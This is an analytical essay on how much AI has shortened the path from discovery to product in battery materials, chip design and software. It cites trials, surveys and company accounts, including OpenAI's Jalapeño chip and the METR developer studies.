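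Microsoft and PNNL do not seem to have published a later battery result for the material, or any plan to manufacture it. In May 2025 PNNL gave the company Ampcera an exclusive option on a different solid electrolyte (Risenmay and Brettman, 2025, *PNNL and Ampcera to Commercialize All-Solid-State Battery Materials*). Brian Abrahamson, PNNL's chief digital officer, had warned from the start that the material might not work at larger scale, and said the important thing was how fast the team had found it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, and the other candidates may be better. But nearly three years later, the best-known case of AI screening for batteries hasn't shortened the time to any product.

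### The study that MIT disavowed

For a few months, economists thought they had good evidence from an industrial laboratory. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a working paper about a US company with more than 1,000 researchers that introduced an AI tool for designing materials. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams using the tool discovered 44% more materials, applied for 39% more patents and came up with 17% more new products than teams without it.

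The paper described a staggered rollout, the design discussed earlier, in which teams got the tool at different times. The paper drew wide press coverage, and two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, had advised on it. They later took doubts about it to the university, which began a confidential review in early February 2025.

On 16 May 2025 MIT disavowed the paper, stating in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the repository hosting it and from the economics journal considering it, and said that the author, Toner-Rodgers, was no longer at the university. Student privacy law prevented MIT from disclosing its review's findings, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong with the data. According to an editor's note from The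 Atlantic, the repository removed the paper because of doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements. Toner-Rodgers had not replied to the magazine's request for comment when it published the note.

The results had seemed plausible partly because people expected testing and manufacturing to be the bottleneck, and the tool was reported to raise the number of new materials by 44% but the number of new products by only 17%. Those figures are no longer usable evidence of a bottleneck. Even if they had been sound, they counted outputs, so they would have measured throughput and not whether any product reached customers sooner.

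No comparable study of an industrial laboratory seems to have replaced it. The remaining evidence is mostly companies' own accounts and experiments in public laboratories. The most useful data are probably private. According to the forum essay on GNoME, the best materials datasets belong to companies such as the chip maker TSMC and the chemical company DuPont, which have little reason to publish how long their projects take.

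### Self-driving laboratories and AI materials companies

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with software that chooses the next experiment from the results of the last. The A-Lab was an early example. *Self-Driving Lab Speeds Up Materials Development* (Bauer, 2026) announced another at Germany's Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in September 2026, and *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) reported one at the University of Nottingham in November. AI is also taking over more of the computing. *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) reports that the US government laboratory has built a team of AI agents that run a complex simulation method from start to finish.

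Investors are also funding AI-driven materials discovery. MIT's *AI-driven labs aim to accelerate materials discovery* (2025) describes Lila Sciences, a start-up whose AI plans and runs experiments in automated laboratories. Tech Times' *Orbital Industries Raises $50M to Use AI for Discovering Exotic New Materials* (2026) reports that Orbital Industries raised $50 million in June 2026 to look for exotic new materials with AI. Fundraising shows that investors expect results, but not whether a company has produced any.

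Martynenko (2026), in *HPCWire covers Mat3ra AlphaFilm*, describes a company project, funded by the US Department of Energy, that aims to develop thin films for computer chips up to 30 times faster, cutting a cycle of weeks or months to days or hours. Thin films suit a self-driving laboratory because their defects are hard to simulate, so a lab has to make and scan the films. But if this cycle takes up a tenth of the time before a chip maker adopts a new film, speeding it up 30 times would make the whole process only 1.1 times faster.

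There are fewer finished discoveries. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that used AI predictions to choose six compounds to make and reported one new crystal, of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. An international team searching the same class of compounds in 2025 found two. These discoveries had the checking that the A-Lab's first paper lacked, and researchers on the team Helix describes expect their next discovery to go faster. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, argue that because data are scarce and synthesis is difficult, AI has to be combined with deep chemical knowledge to turn predictions into real materials.

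### From a working sample to the market

Nobody appears to have published a measured time from an AI prediction to pilot production, the small-scale manufacturing that comes before a full factory. The nearest figure is the nine months or less that Microsoft and PNNL took to reach a prototype, and the slower work comes after that.

The chemists' recipe would be hard to scale up. They used 99.99% pure yttrium chloride and worked in a sealed box of argon with almost no moisture, because humidity damages the crystals. A factory would have to keep tonnes of powder equally dry, find cheaper ingredients that still work, and heat large batches as evenly as a small pellet. A change at any of these steps can alter the product enough to require new tests.

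Customers then have to trust the material. According to Microsoft's article, the next stage would involve hundreds of batteries, thousands of charging cycles and different battery shapes and sizes. A test battery that takes four hours to charge and four to discharge completes three cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take about 11 months. Engineers can test many batteries at once and heat them to speed up aging, but a car maker will want evidence that covers ten years or more of use. Murugesan hopes for software that predicts how a battery will perform after 10,000 cycles. If customers came to accept such predictions, AI could save more time here than it has in screening. Like drug regulators, though, they would first need to see that the predictions were accurate.

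Published development times vary widely, partly because people count from different starting points. Microsoft's article counts lithium-ion batteries from the early 1900s, when lithium first drew attention, to the 1990s. Sony launched the first commercial cells in 1991, 11 years after researchers reported the cathode material used in them. Perovskite solar cells, a cheap alternative to silicon, first appeared in a laboratory in 2009, and the first commercial panels shipped in 2024. Their efficiency rose from about 4% to more than 25% in roughly a decade, but making them last outdoors took longer. Neodymium magnets went from discovery in the early 1980s to mass production within about three years. They were made in much the same way as the magnets they replaced, and buyers already had uses for a stronger magnet.

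These examples are all successes, so they don't show how many promising materials never reached the market. But they suggest that familiar manufacturing methods and a ready customer can matter more than a quick discovery.

If a conventional team would have needed three years to reach the prototype that Microsoft and PNNL built in nine months, AI would have saved a little over two years, or 11% to 23% of a path that takes 10 to 20 years. Three years is a generous assumption, because their material was close to known ones. AI could save more time if the material failed during scale-up, because each search for a replacement would also be faster. It would save none if no later stage followed, as seems to have happened here.

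## Chips: from design to working silicon

A factory has usually proved the materials and manufacturing methods before a chip company starts designing. Much of the company's work also happens in software, where engineers can test a change without making anything. AI could therefore shorten chip projects more than materials projects. But each attempt at manufacture still takes months, and most new chips need more than one.

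### Where the time goes

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, divides a chip project into 13 stages that take several years in all. EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design chips. Once a company has its specification, architects divide the chip into blocks and plan how data will move between them. Engineers then describe each block in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what the circuit does on every tick of its clock.

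Verification engineers check this code. At a point called the RTL freeze, the team stops adding features and accepts only fixes. In physical design, software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the chip and routes the wires between them. After final checks, the design is ready for tape-out.

Fabrication takes three to four months because each silicon wafer goes through thousands of processing steps. Engineers then test the first chips, build them into boards and servers, and correct the design if necessary before the factory increases production. The stages overlap, and engineers sometimes have to return to an earlier one. For example, they may have to rewrite the code if a signal arrives too late in the physical layout.

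Verification is the largest job. Wong and colleagues say it can take up to 70% of a project's total effort, depending on the design. Effort means working hours, so it doesn't convert directly into calendar time. But if verification set the pace for half of a two-year design stage, and AI made it twice as fast, the stage would take 18 months.

Companies may use the gain to design more complex chips rather than to finish sooner, though. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and design productivity about 20%. The work needed for a typical new chip therefore grows by a quarter every year, and a tool that doubled every engineer's output would offset only about three years of that growth. After that, a team of the same size would take as long as it did before the tool, but to design a far more complex chip.

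### What AI tools do in chip design

The oldest commercial use of AI in chip design is tuning the settings of layout software. There are many settings, a single run can take a day or more, and engineers used to choose the settings by experience. In 2020 Synopsys, one of the three main EDA companies, launched DSO.ai, which tries combinations of settings and learns from the results. Early in 2023 the company said that customers had used the tool in 100 commercial tape-outs, and that some had more than tripled their productivity. Vendors tend to quote satisfied customers, so these productivity gains may not be typical, but the task suits AI because a computer can score each attempt on speed, power and area without human input.

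NVIDIA has described a larger saving on a narrower task. A company that moves to a new manufacturing process has to redraw its standard cells, the small circuits from which it builds larger ones. In 2022 Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, said this used to occupy about ten people for most of a year, and that the company's AI tool could do 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of graphics processors. This saves a lot of labour, but a company needs new cells only when it changes process, and it can prepare them before a particular chip project begins. The tool therefore probably shortens any one chip project only slightly.

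Published tests of how well AI writes chip design code go out of date quickly. In mid-2025, NVIDIA researchers gave language models 783 problems written by experienced hardware engineers, and the best models solved about a third of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Models have improved greatly since. Better code generation helps most if the code also needs less checking, because verifying code takes more effort than writing it.

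AI also helps to choose tests. A team may rerun tens of thousands of randomly generated tests after each change, and many of them test parts of the design that others have already covered. Cadence, another EDA company, sells a simulator that learns which tests to keep, and has said it can reach the same coverage up to five times faster. That figure is a vendor's best case and measures computing time. An engineer still has to work out why a test failed, and companies are now using AI agents for this work.

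#### The dispute over Google's layout method

The best-known and most disputed result in the field comes from a 2021 paper in *Nature*. Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described a system that arranged a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, in under six hours. They said its layouts matched or beat those that human experts took months to produce. The system placed the blocks one at a time, received a score that rewarded short wires and little crowding, and improved by training on earlier chips. Google used it on its own AI processors (TPUs).

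In 2023 a team at the University of California, San Diego, led by Andrew Kahng, rebuilt the method and tested it on public designs. A commercial tool usually outperformed it, as did simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that improves a design through repeated random changes. Kahng later retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the *Nature* paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher at Synopsys, argued separately that the paper's comparisons were weak and that outsiders could not reproduce them.

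Google's researchers replied that the San Diego team had not trained the system on other chips first, had given it much less computing power and had used older manufacturing technology. They also pointed out that Markov's employer sells competing tools. The objection about training is serious, because learning from earlier chips was the paper's main idea. But the chips Google used for that training are secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the original experiment.

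*Nature* investigated, let the paper stand, and in September 2024 published an addendum with more detail about the method, but the two sides still disagree. Google, which now calls the system AlphaChip, released a pre-trained version and said the system had placed blocks in three generations of TPU. In the latest, it placed 25 blocks, with wires about 6% shorter than in the experts' layouts.

The dispute matters more for the method's reputation than for how long chip projects take. The San Diego team's results imply that ordinary software can also place these blocks in hours, so a company doesn't need Google's method to avoid months of manual work. Placing blocks is only an early step in physical design, and the *Nature* paper did not measure whether any chip taped out sooner.

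### Jalapeño's clocks

On 24 June 2026 OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference, which means running a trained AI model to answer requests. They said it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months and that they believed no advanced high-performance custom chip had been developed faster. They credited close work between hardware and software teams, Broadcom's expertise, and the use of OpenAI's own models to speed up parts of the design. A bullet point in the announcement gives nine months "from design to production", which cannot be right because OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production in August.

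*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, gives a longer figure of about 16 months, from the first hiring in mid-2024 to the tape-out in November 2025. A talk by OpenAI's engineers at the Hot Chips conference explains most of the difference. The nine months began with the first RTL code, while the architecture concept dates from late 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

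| Starting point | End point | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| First RTL code, early 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Architecture concept, late 2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 12 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 16 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | First planned use, end of 2026 | 30 months |
| First hiring, mid-2024 | Large shipments, late 2027 | 41 months |

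The nine-month figure leaves out planning and architecture, and the 16-month figure includes recruiting a team, which OpenAI won't have to repeat for its next chip. Even 16 months is well below the two to three years that people in the industry often give as the normal time to develop a custom chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual design time at 18 months to two years. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by Futurum, an analyst firm that works for technology companies, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast. The 12-month figure is the fairest one to compare with Futurum's range, and it suggests that OpenAI and Broadcom saved six months to a year over a fast conventional project.

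#### What Broadcom brought

Some of that saving would probably have happened without AI. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom supplied knowledge of connectivity and other areas. Broadcom had spent a decade making custom AI chips, including Google's TPUs, and according to Futurum had already worked out how to package large processors with stacks of memory. Tom's Hardware says Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic across customers' chips.

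Wong and colleagues say that only 20% to 30% of the RTL code in most modern chips is custom, and companies license or reuse the rest. OpenAI and Broadcom have not published the split for Jalapeño. If it was typical, the companies spent the nine months writing and checking perhaps a quarter of the code and fitting it to blocks that already worked.

#### What the models did

According to Futurum, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said at a Synopsys event that his engineers started hundreds of agents in the evening to run verification, fix signals that arrived too late and shrink circuits. The agents read the logs, looked for the cause of each problem, changed the settings and tried again. This would shorten the schedule mainly because the agents work overnight, when a human team would leave a failed run until morning.

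At Hot Chips the team said it had made major changes to the design up to the day of the RTL freeze. It also compared AI-optimised circuits with human-designed ones and found, for example, that the chip's matrix unit was 10% smaller. These are measured gains in chip quality, but OpenAI has published no comparable measurement of time, such as how long verification took with and without agents on similar blocks.

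Shan and colleagues say the timeline shows that AI is speeding up chip design. They also credit heavy spending and an exceptionally good team, either of which could have shortened the project. OpenAI invited them to see the chip, but they checked its performance in the laboratory themselves. Futurum suggests watching whether the second generation arrives faster. A faster second chip would be useful evidence, but teams usually reuse much of their first chip in the second, which could also shorten the project.

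AI also shortened work after the tape-out. A new chip needs kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic calculations on it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that within two months, engineers using the company's coding agent had three publicly downloadable models running well on the chip, including one of OpenAI's own, although none was in the original plan. For some parts of one model, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those written by human experts. Unfinished software can delay the use of a working chip, so faster kernel development may prove as valuable as faster design.

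#### Whether the chip is in service

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported that Jalapeño was serving customers. In June, according to Axios, Broadcom expected Microsoft and other partners to start using the chips commercially before the end of 2026. OpenAI said in August that it still planned to begin deployment by then. Shan and colleagues expected production to rise gradually during 2027, with most of the output coming at the end of that year.

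A faster tape-out does not speed up the financing or construction of the data centre where a chip will run. The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips* reported at the start of December that OpenAI was negotiating to put about 300 megawatts of its Jalapeño chips in a data centre it would lease from SB Energy. Sina Finance's *OpenAI 商谈将其"Jalapeño"AI 芯片部署至* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the same report, says that large shipments will not begin until late 2027. Faisal's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips* (2026) reports that SB Energy was still negotiating the loans to build the site, at interest rates in the high teens.

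### Few chips work first time

While AI tools were spreading, the share of chips that could go into production from their first manufactured version fell sharply. The main evidence is a survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, the third big design-software company. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (Siemens, 2026) shows that 5% of respondents who worked on custom chips reported this first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024.

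Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) surveyed 604 people, of whom 320 worked on custom chips and 284 on FPGAs (chips that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture). If all 320 answered the question, 16 reported success, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate between about 3% and 8%. The drop from 14.4% is therefore probably real for the kind of people surveyed, though they may not represent all chip projects.

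Comparisons with surveys before 2024 are less reliable because the survey changed how it recruits participants. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that through 2022 the survey recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens's own training site. Since 2024 it has used a company that supplies survey participants and screens them for relevant experience. The 2022 survey found a success rate of 24%, and some of the fall to 14.4% may come from asking different people. The change in recruitment does not affect the comparison between 2024 and 2026.

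A shift in the mix of projects could also lower the rate. Siemens EDA reports particularly strong participation from teams working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

#### The explanations offered

Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the survey, thinks the problem has changed. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that a product can fail once the chip's parts interact with real software, even if every part passed its own tests. For instance, firmware might switch off one block to save power while another is still sending it data. Respondents still blamed ordinary logic errors for many redesigns, but they also reported problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security.

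Foster's other explanation, in Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, written about the 2024 results, is that carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands now design chips without the experience that older chip companies built up over decades. Some of these newcomers come from software, where a team can release early and patch later, and they tend to give verification too little time. OpenAI is a newcomer of this kind, which makes Broadcom's part in Jalapeño more important.

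Foster warns that the study does not show that any one of these factors causes the lower success rate. Several things changed at once, and the survey asked people about their projects without comparing matched groups. Siemens sells verification software, and the article about newcomers ends by recommending it.

The measure also does not distinguish a redesign that fixes a fault from one that improves the chip. OpenAI had a revised version of Jalapeño, called B0, in the factory by late August. Shan and colleagues say it delivers about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, which ran large models without trouble. If B0 is the version that goes into mass production, Jalapeño will not count as a first-silicon success, even though its first silicon worked.

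#### Late projects and the use of AI

Siemens EDA found that most projects in 2026 were behind schedule. Siemens' *Part 12* reported that 66% of custom-chip projects were late in the 2022 survey, before the change in recruitment. Lateness is a poor guide to speed because it depends on what managers promised. If a team plans for 12 months because it expects AI to help, and then takes 15, it is late but may still be faster than before.

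The 2026 survey was the first in the series to ask about AI in verification. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants used it beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly across their verification work. They used it most for tracing the causes of faults, writing tests and analysing which parts of a design the tests had covered. They said the main benefits were higher productivity and faster debugging, and the main obstacles were connecting AI to existing tools, poor data and lack of trust, rather than cost.

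These answers can't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The survey counted older machine-learning methods as AI, and nearly everyone used some of it, so few projects without AI remain for comparison. First-silicon success might have fallen further without AI. The results suggest that any help AI has given verification so far has not kept up with the growing difficulty of the chips.

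### What better design tools cannot shorten

Fabrication is the stage of chip development whose duration is most clearly fixed. A factory builds a chip layer by layer, and no design tool changes how long a layer takes. A customer can pay to have an urgent batch processed first, but that delays other customers' wafers.

After fabrication, the packaging plant joins the processor to its memory and mounts both on a base. Jalapeño's dates suggest that packaging and delivery take roughly two months. Three to four months of fabrication after a November tape-out would end in February or March 2026. Shan and colleagues say that OpenAI had worked on actual chips for only three months by late August, which implies they arrived around May. But according to a Hot Chips slide, OpenAI's coding model was running on the chip in early 2026, so packaging and delivery may have taken less time.

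A redesign repeats both steps. How long this takes depends on the fault, because the factory makes the transistors first and adds the wiring above them. If engineers can fix the fault by changing only the wiring, the factory can finish wafers it set aside after making the transistors, which may halve the fabrication time. Companies usually name such a revision A1. A name like B0 means the transistor layers changed too, so the factory has to start from bare silicon and the company has to pay for new masks, the patterns used to print each layer. Wong and colleagues put the cost of a full set for an advanced process at tens of millions of dollars.

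The table is an estimate for an advanced AI chip that needs one full redesign. The fabrication figure is the middle of the published range, and the other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| Concept to tape-out | 24 |
| First fabrication | 3.5 |
| Packaging the samples | 1.5 |
| Testing the samples | 3 |
| Redesign: corrections (2.5), fabrication (3.5), packaging (1.5), retesting (1.5) | 9 |
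| Final reliability tests | 2 |
| First production batch, fabrication and packaging | 5 |
| **Total** | **48** |

Half of the four years comes after the first tape-out. Fabrication and packaging take 15 months, or 31% of the total. Reliability tests add two more, partly because a standard test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. After tape-out, AI might help most with testing and corrections, which take seven months.

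If AI halved the time to tape-out, the project would still take 36 months and be only 1.33 times as fast, because the other stages would take as long as before (Amdahl's law). Avoiding the redesign would save nine months, as much as cutting the time to tape-out by more than a third. Doing both would bring the project down to 27 months. Verification tools may therefore be worth more for the faults they catch than for the engineers' time they save. A team that rushes verification to tape out two months early loses time on average if the rush causes a redesign more than about 22% of the time.

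If the survey's drop from 14.4% to 5% means that nine more projects in every hundred need one full redesign, the same figures imply that the average project gets longer by less than a month, a smaller effect than the drop might suggest. The effect would be larger if more projects also needed a third or fourth version.

Limited capacity can lengthen all of these times. Futurum points out that Jalapeño competes with Google's and Meta's chips for the same packaging lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. Futurum thinks this could delay deployment more than design did. By Little's law, the queue for those lines would grow if AI helped every company reach tape-out sooner and TSMC added no capacity.

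## Software: from faster coding to faster releases

Software needs no factory, no trials on patients and usually no regulator's approval, and a team can put a finished change into use within hours. This makes it the field where AI is most likely to shorten the whole path from idea to product. It also has the best data, because programmers work in systems that record when they save, submit and release each piece of code.

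A programmer saves work in small commits, then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes. Once a reviewer approves, someone merges the changes into the shared code. The team periodically packages the merged changes into a release, a numbered version for users.

### How long a programming task takes

Between February and June 2025, the nonprofit METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they already knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026).

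The programmers thought AI had made them faster, but it had slowed them down. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that they had forecast that AI would make them 24% faster, and Alenezi notes that they afterward estimated a time saving of 20%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken them about 119 minutes with it, but they would have believed it took about 80. Since they got even the direction wrong, surveys of time saved deserve little weight, including TD Cowen's survey of drug industry leaders.

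Trials in other settings have found gains. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26% in three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Alenezi cites another trial in which programmers using AI finished a small, self-contained exercise 55.8% faster. An expert who knows a large project well probably has less to gain from AI than someone starting a small program from scratch.

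METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, working on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

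METR calls this "only very weak evidence" of how much more AI now helps, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

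Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four. The total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer leaves the four tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial, so developers had less reason to put up with working by hand. Some gave up on tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Timekeeping also became harder, because a developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while it runs. The developer might then log two hours for each task when only two hours have passed in total.

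Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is. METR therefore considers its estimates a likely lower bound, and thinks AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It is considering other designs, but each has a weakness. For example, randomly assigning AI to developers instead of tasks would prevent them from holding back particular tasks, but even more of AI's keenest users might refuse to join.

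By Amdahl's law, if programming takes a third of the time between a request and a release, cutting programming time by 18% shortens the total by only 6%.

### How much of the extra code reaches a release

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing and reviewing code, to find out how much of the gain in coding remains after the later steps. They compared three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Supervised agents edit and run code while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task alone and return a pull request.

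The economists dated each developer's first use of a tool from public traces, such as a pull request that an agent opened, and from Microsoft's internal usage records. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been worse matches because many were already using AI without leaving a public trace.

The table shows how much weekly output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the effects of the three generations.

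| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The figures in the last column combine different groups of people, because the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. They therefore don't show the effect of autonomous agents alone. Demirer and colleagues made no separate estimate for autonomous agents, which could not publish releases themselves. But many of the developers behind the 20% figure for supervised agents also used autonomous ones, so that figure probably includes some of the autonomous agents' effect.

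Developers may also adopt a new tool just as they are about to get busy, which would inflate every number in the table. To check this, the economists applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub's paid plan had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was associated with a lasting 23% rise, far below the 109% for supervised agents. Both products also had much smaller effects than AI at every later step.

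The estimate for releases is still the least certain. It leaves out most developers, because they had published no release in the weeks before adoption. It also varies widely by tool, from 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code to almost nothing among users of OpenAI's Codex.

Releases per week measure throughput. If a team publishes 30% more releases, the average gap between them shrinks by about 23%, for instance from ten weeks to a little under eight. Users get new versions sooner, but the release rate doesn't show how long any one feature took to go from request to release.

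#### Why the gain shrinks

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each step combines the previous step's output with human effort, such as reviewing and deciding what to ship. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra code adds nothing without extra human effort, while at one or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human effort. They estimate *σ* at 0.25, which is close to the case where human effort is the bottleneck.

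Below one, there is a ceiling on how much a step's output can grow when human effort stays the same, however much code arrives:

largest possible output, relative to before = (1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the step's output rises when the previous step delivers 1% more. If *θ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.25, output can grow at most 1.26 times. If *σ* is 0.5 instead, the formula becomes 1/(1 − *θ*), the same form as the limit in Amdahl's law, and output can at most double.

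The ceiling holds only if people don't change how they spend their time. A developer who no longer has to write code can spend the saved hours reviewing it, which would raise the output of the later steps. The economists left this out to keep the model solvable, so it probably exaggerates how tight the bottleneck will remain.

#### Inside companies

Less of the gain from AI seems to reach finished work at companies with paying customers than in public projects on GitHub. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all.

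After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished tasks, which the firms' tracking software counts once the code is in use, did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also checked whether tasks had become larger, which would hide a gain, and found no sign of it. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes.

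The increases in code are smaller than those on GitHub partly because they are averages across everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use AI. The data came from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams, but Jellyfish did not review the findings.

### Change lead time

Change lead time, the time from committing a change to running it in production, is the most common measure of duration in software. The evidence on how AI affects it is weaker than the evidence on how AI affects output.

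Faros AI, another company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, collected data on more than 10,000 developers. According to Farrag, merged pull requests rose 98% and review time rose 91%, while company-level measures of delivery stayed flat. Faros has a commercial interest in the result, because managers who suspect a hidden bottleneck are more likely to buy a tool that finds it. The figures are at least consistent with one another. If a change used to take two days to write and one to review, halving the writing time and adding 91% to the review time would only reduce the total from three days to 2.9.

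The research programme DORA surveys thousands of practitioners each year. In its 2024 report, teams that used more AI delivered slightly less and had more failures. The 2025 report, based on nearly 5,000 respondents, linked AI use to higher throughput but still to lower stability. DORA concluded that AI amplifies the strengths and weaknesses a team already has. Better tools or more practice with them could explain the change. But both reports depend on people judging their own teams, and METR's programmers were poor judges of their own speed.

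The largest measured improvement comes from a very small study. Gunawan and colleagues compared one team's change lead time over two sprints, which are short, fixed periods of work. According to Alenezi, lead time fell by 39.2% with AI, and the share of changes that caused a failure fell from 14.3% to 8.7%. The team made only 42 changes. If half of them came from each sprint, the drop in failures is about one change. A single slow change could also have moved the average lead time a lot.

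Lead time starts at the commit, so writing code faster cannot account for most of a drop in it. The team must have reviewed, tested or released its changes faster, or made them smaller.

### The queue for review

Agents now produce a large share of the changes that people have to review. They started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March (Rojas 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). If people had kept opening as many as in March, the total would have grown by nearly 40% by September.

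Each change also takes its author's time after it is written. At Google, authors spend about 60 minutes on a typical change between sending it for review and submitting it, according to Bhati. If an agent cuts the writing from three hours to 30 minutes, the author's total time falls from four hours to an hour and a half.

The most detailed record of a growing review queue is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

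The company reached its target in the tenth month. An active developer opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The pull requests were also larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers cannot tell how much of it was due to AI.

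Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain METR's first result, since the programmers in that study worked on mature projects.

Pull requests at the company more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Waits grew, as Little's law implies when work arrives faster than reviewers can clear it. Before the surge, nine in ten of the changes on which a colleague wrote comments were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That time rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 hours in 2026.

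Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from first commit to merge than similar-sized ones by the same author in the same month. The extra time was mostly in review, while the time from first commit to opening the pull request was only slightly shorter. This comparison leaves out any time that AI saved before the first commit, so the total time from request to merged code may still have fallen.

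These results probably overstate how much a typical company would benefit from AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. It also chose the number of merged changes as its target, and that number doubled without reflecting the slowdown in careful reviews.

### Whether agent-written changes last

Changes that reviewers reject or later undo waste review time. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared about 33,600 pull requests from five commercial agents with about 4,000 from people, all opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in popular public projects.

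Projects merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex, 76% of those from people and 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. By the attrition formula, a project would have to review 2.3 Copilot proposals for each one it accepted, compared with 1.2 from Codex and 1.3 from people. An agent with a low acceptance rate can therefore lengthen the review queue even if all its merged changes are good.

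Kraishan measured how often merged changes were reverted, or undone, within 90 days. The rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin, an agent made by Cognition. The other three agents were close to the human rate. To end up with 100 lasting changes, a team would need to merge about 107 from Codex, 113 from people or 117 from Devin. These differences affect speed less than the differences in acceptance do.

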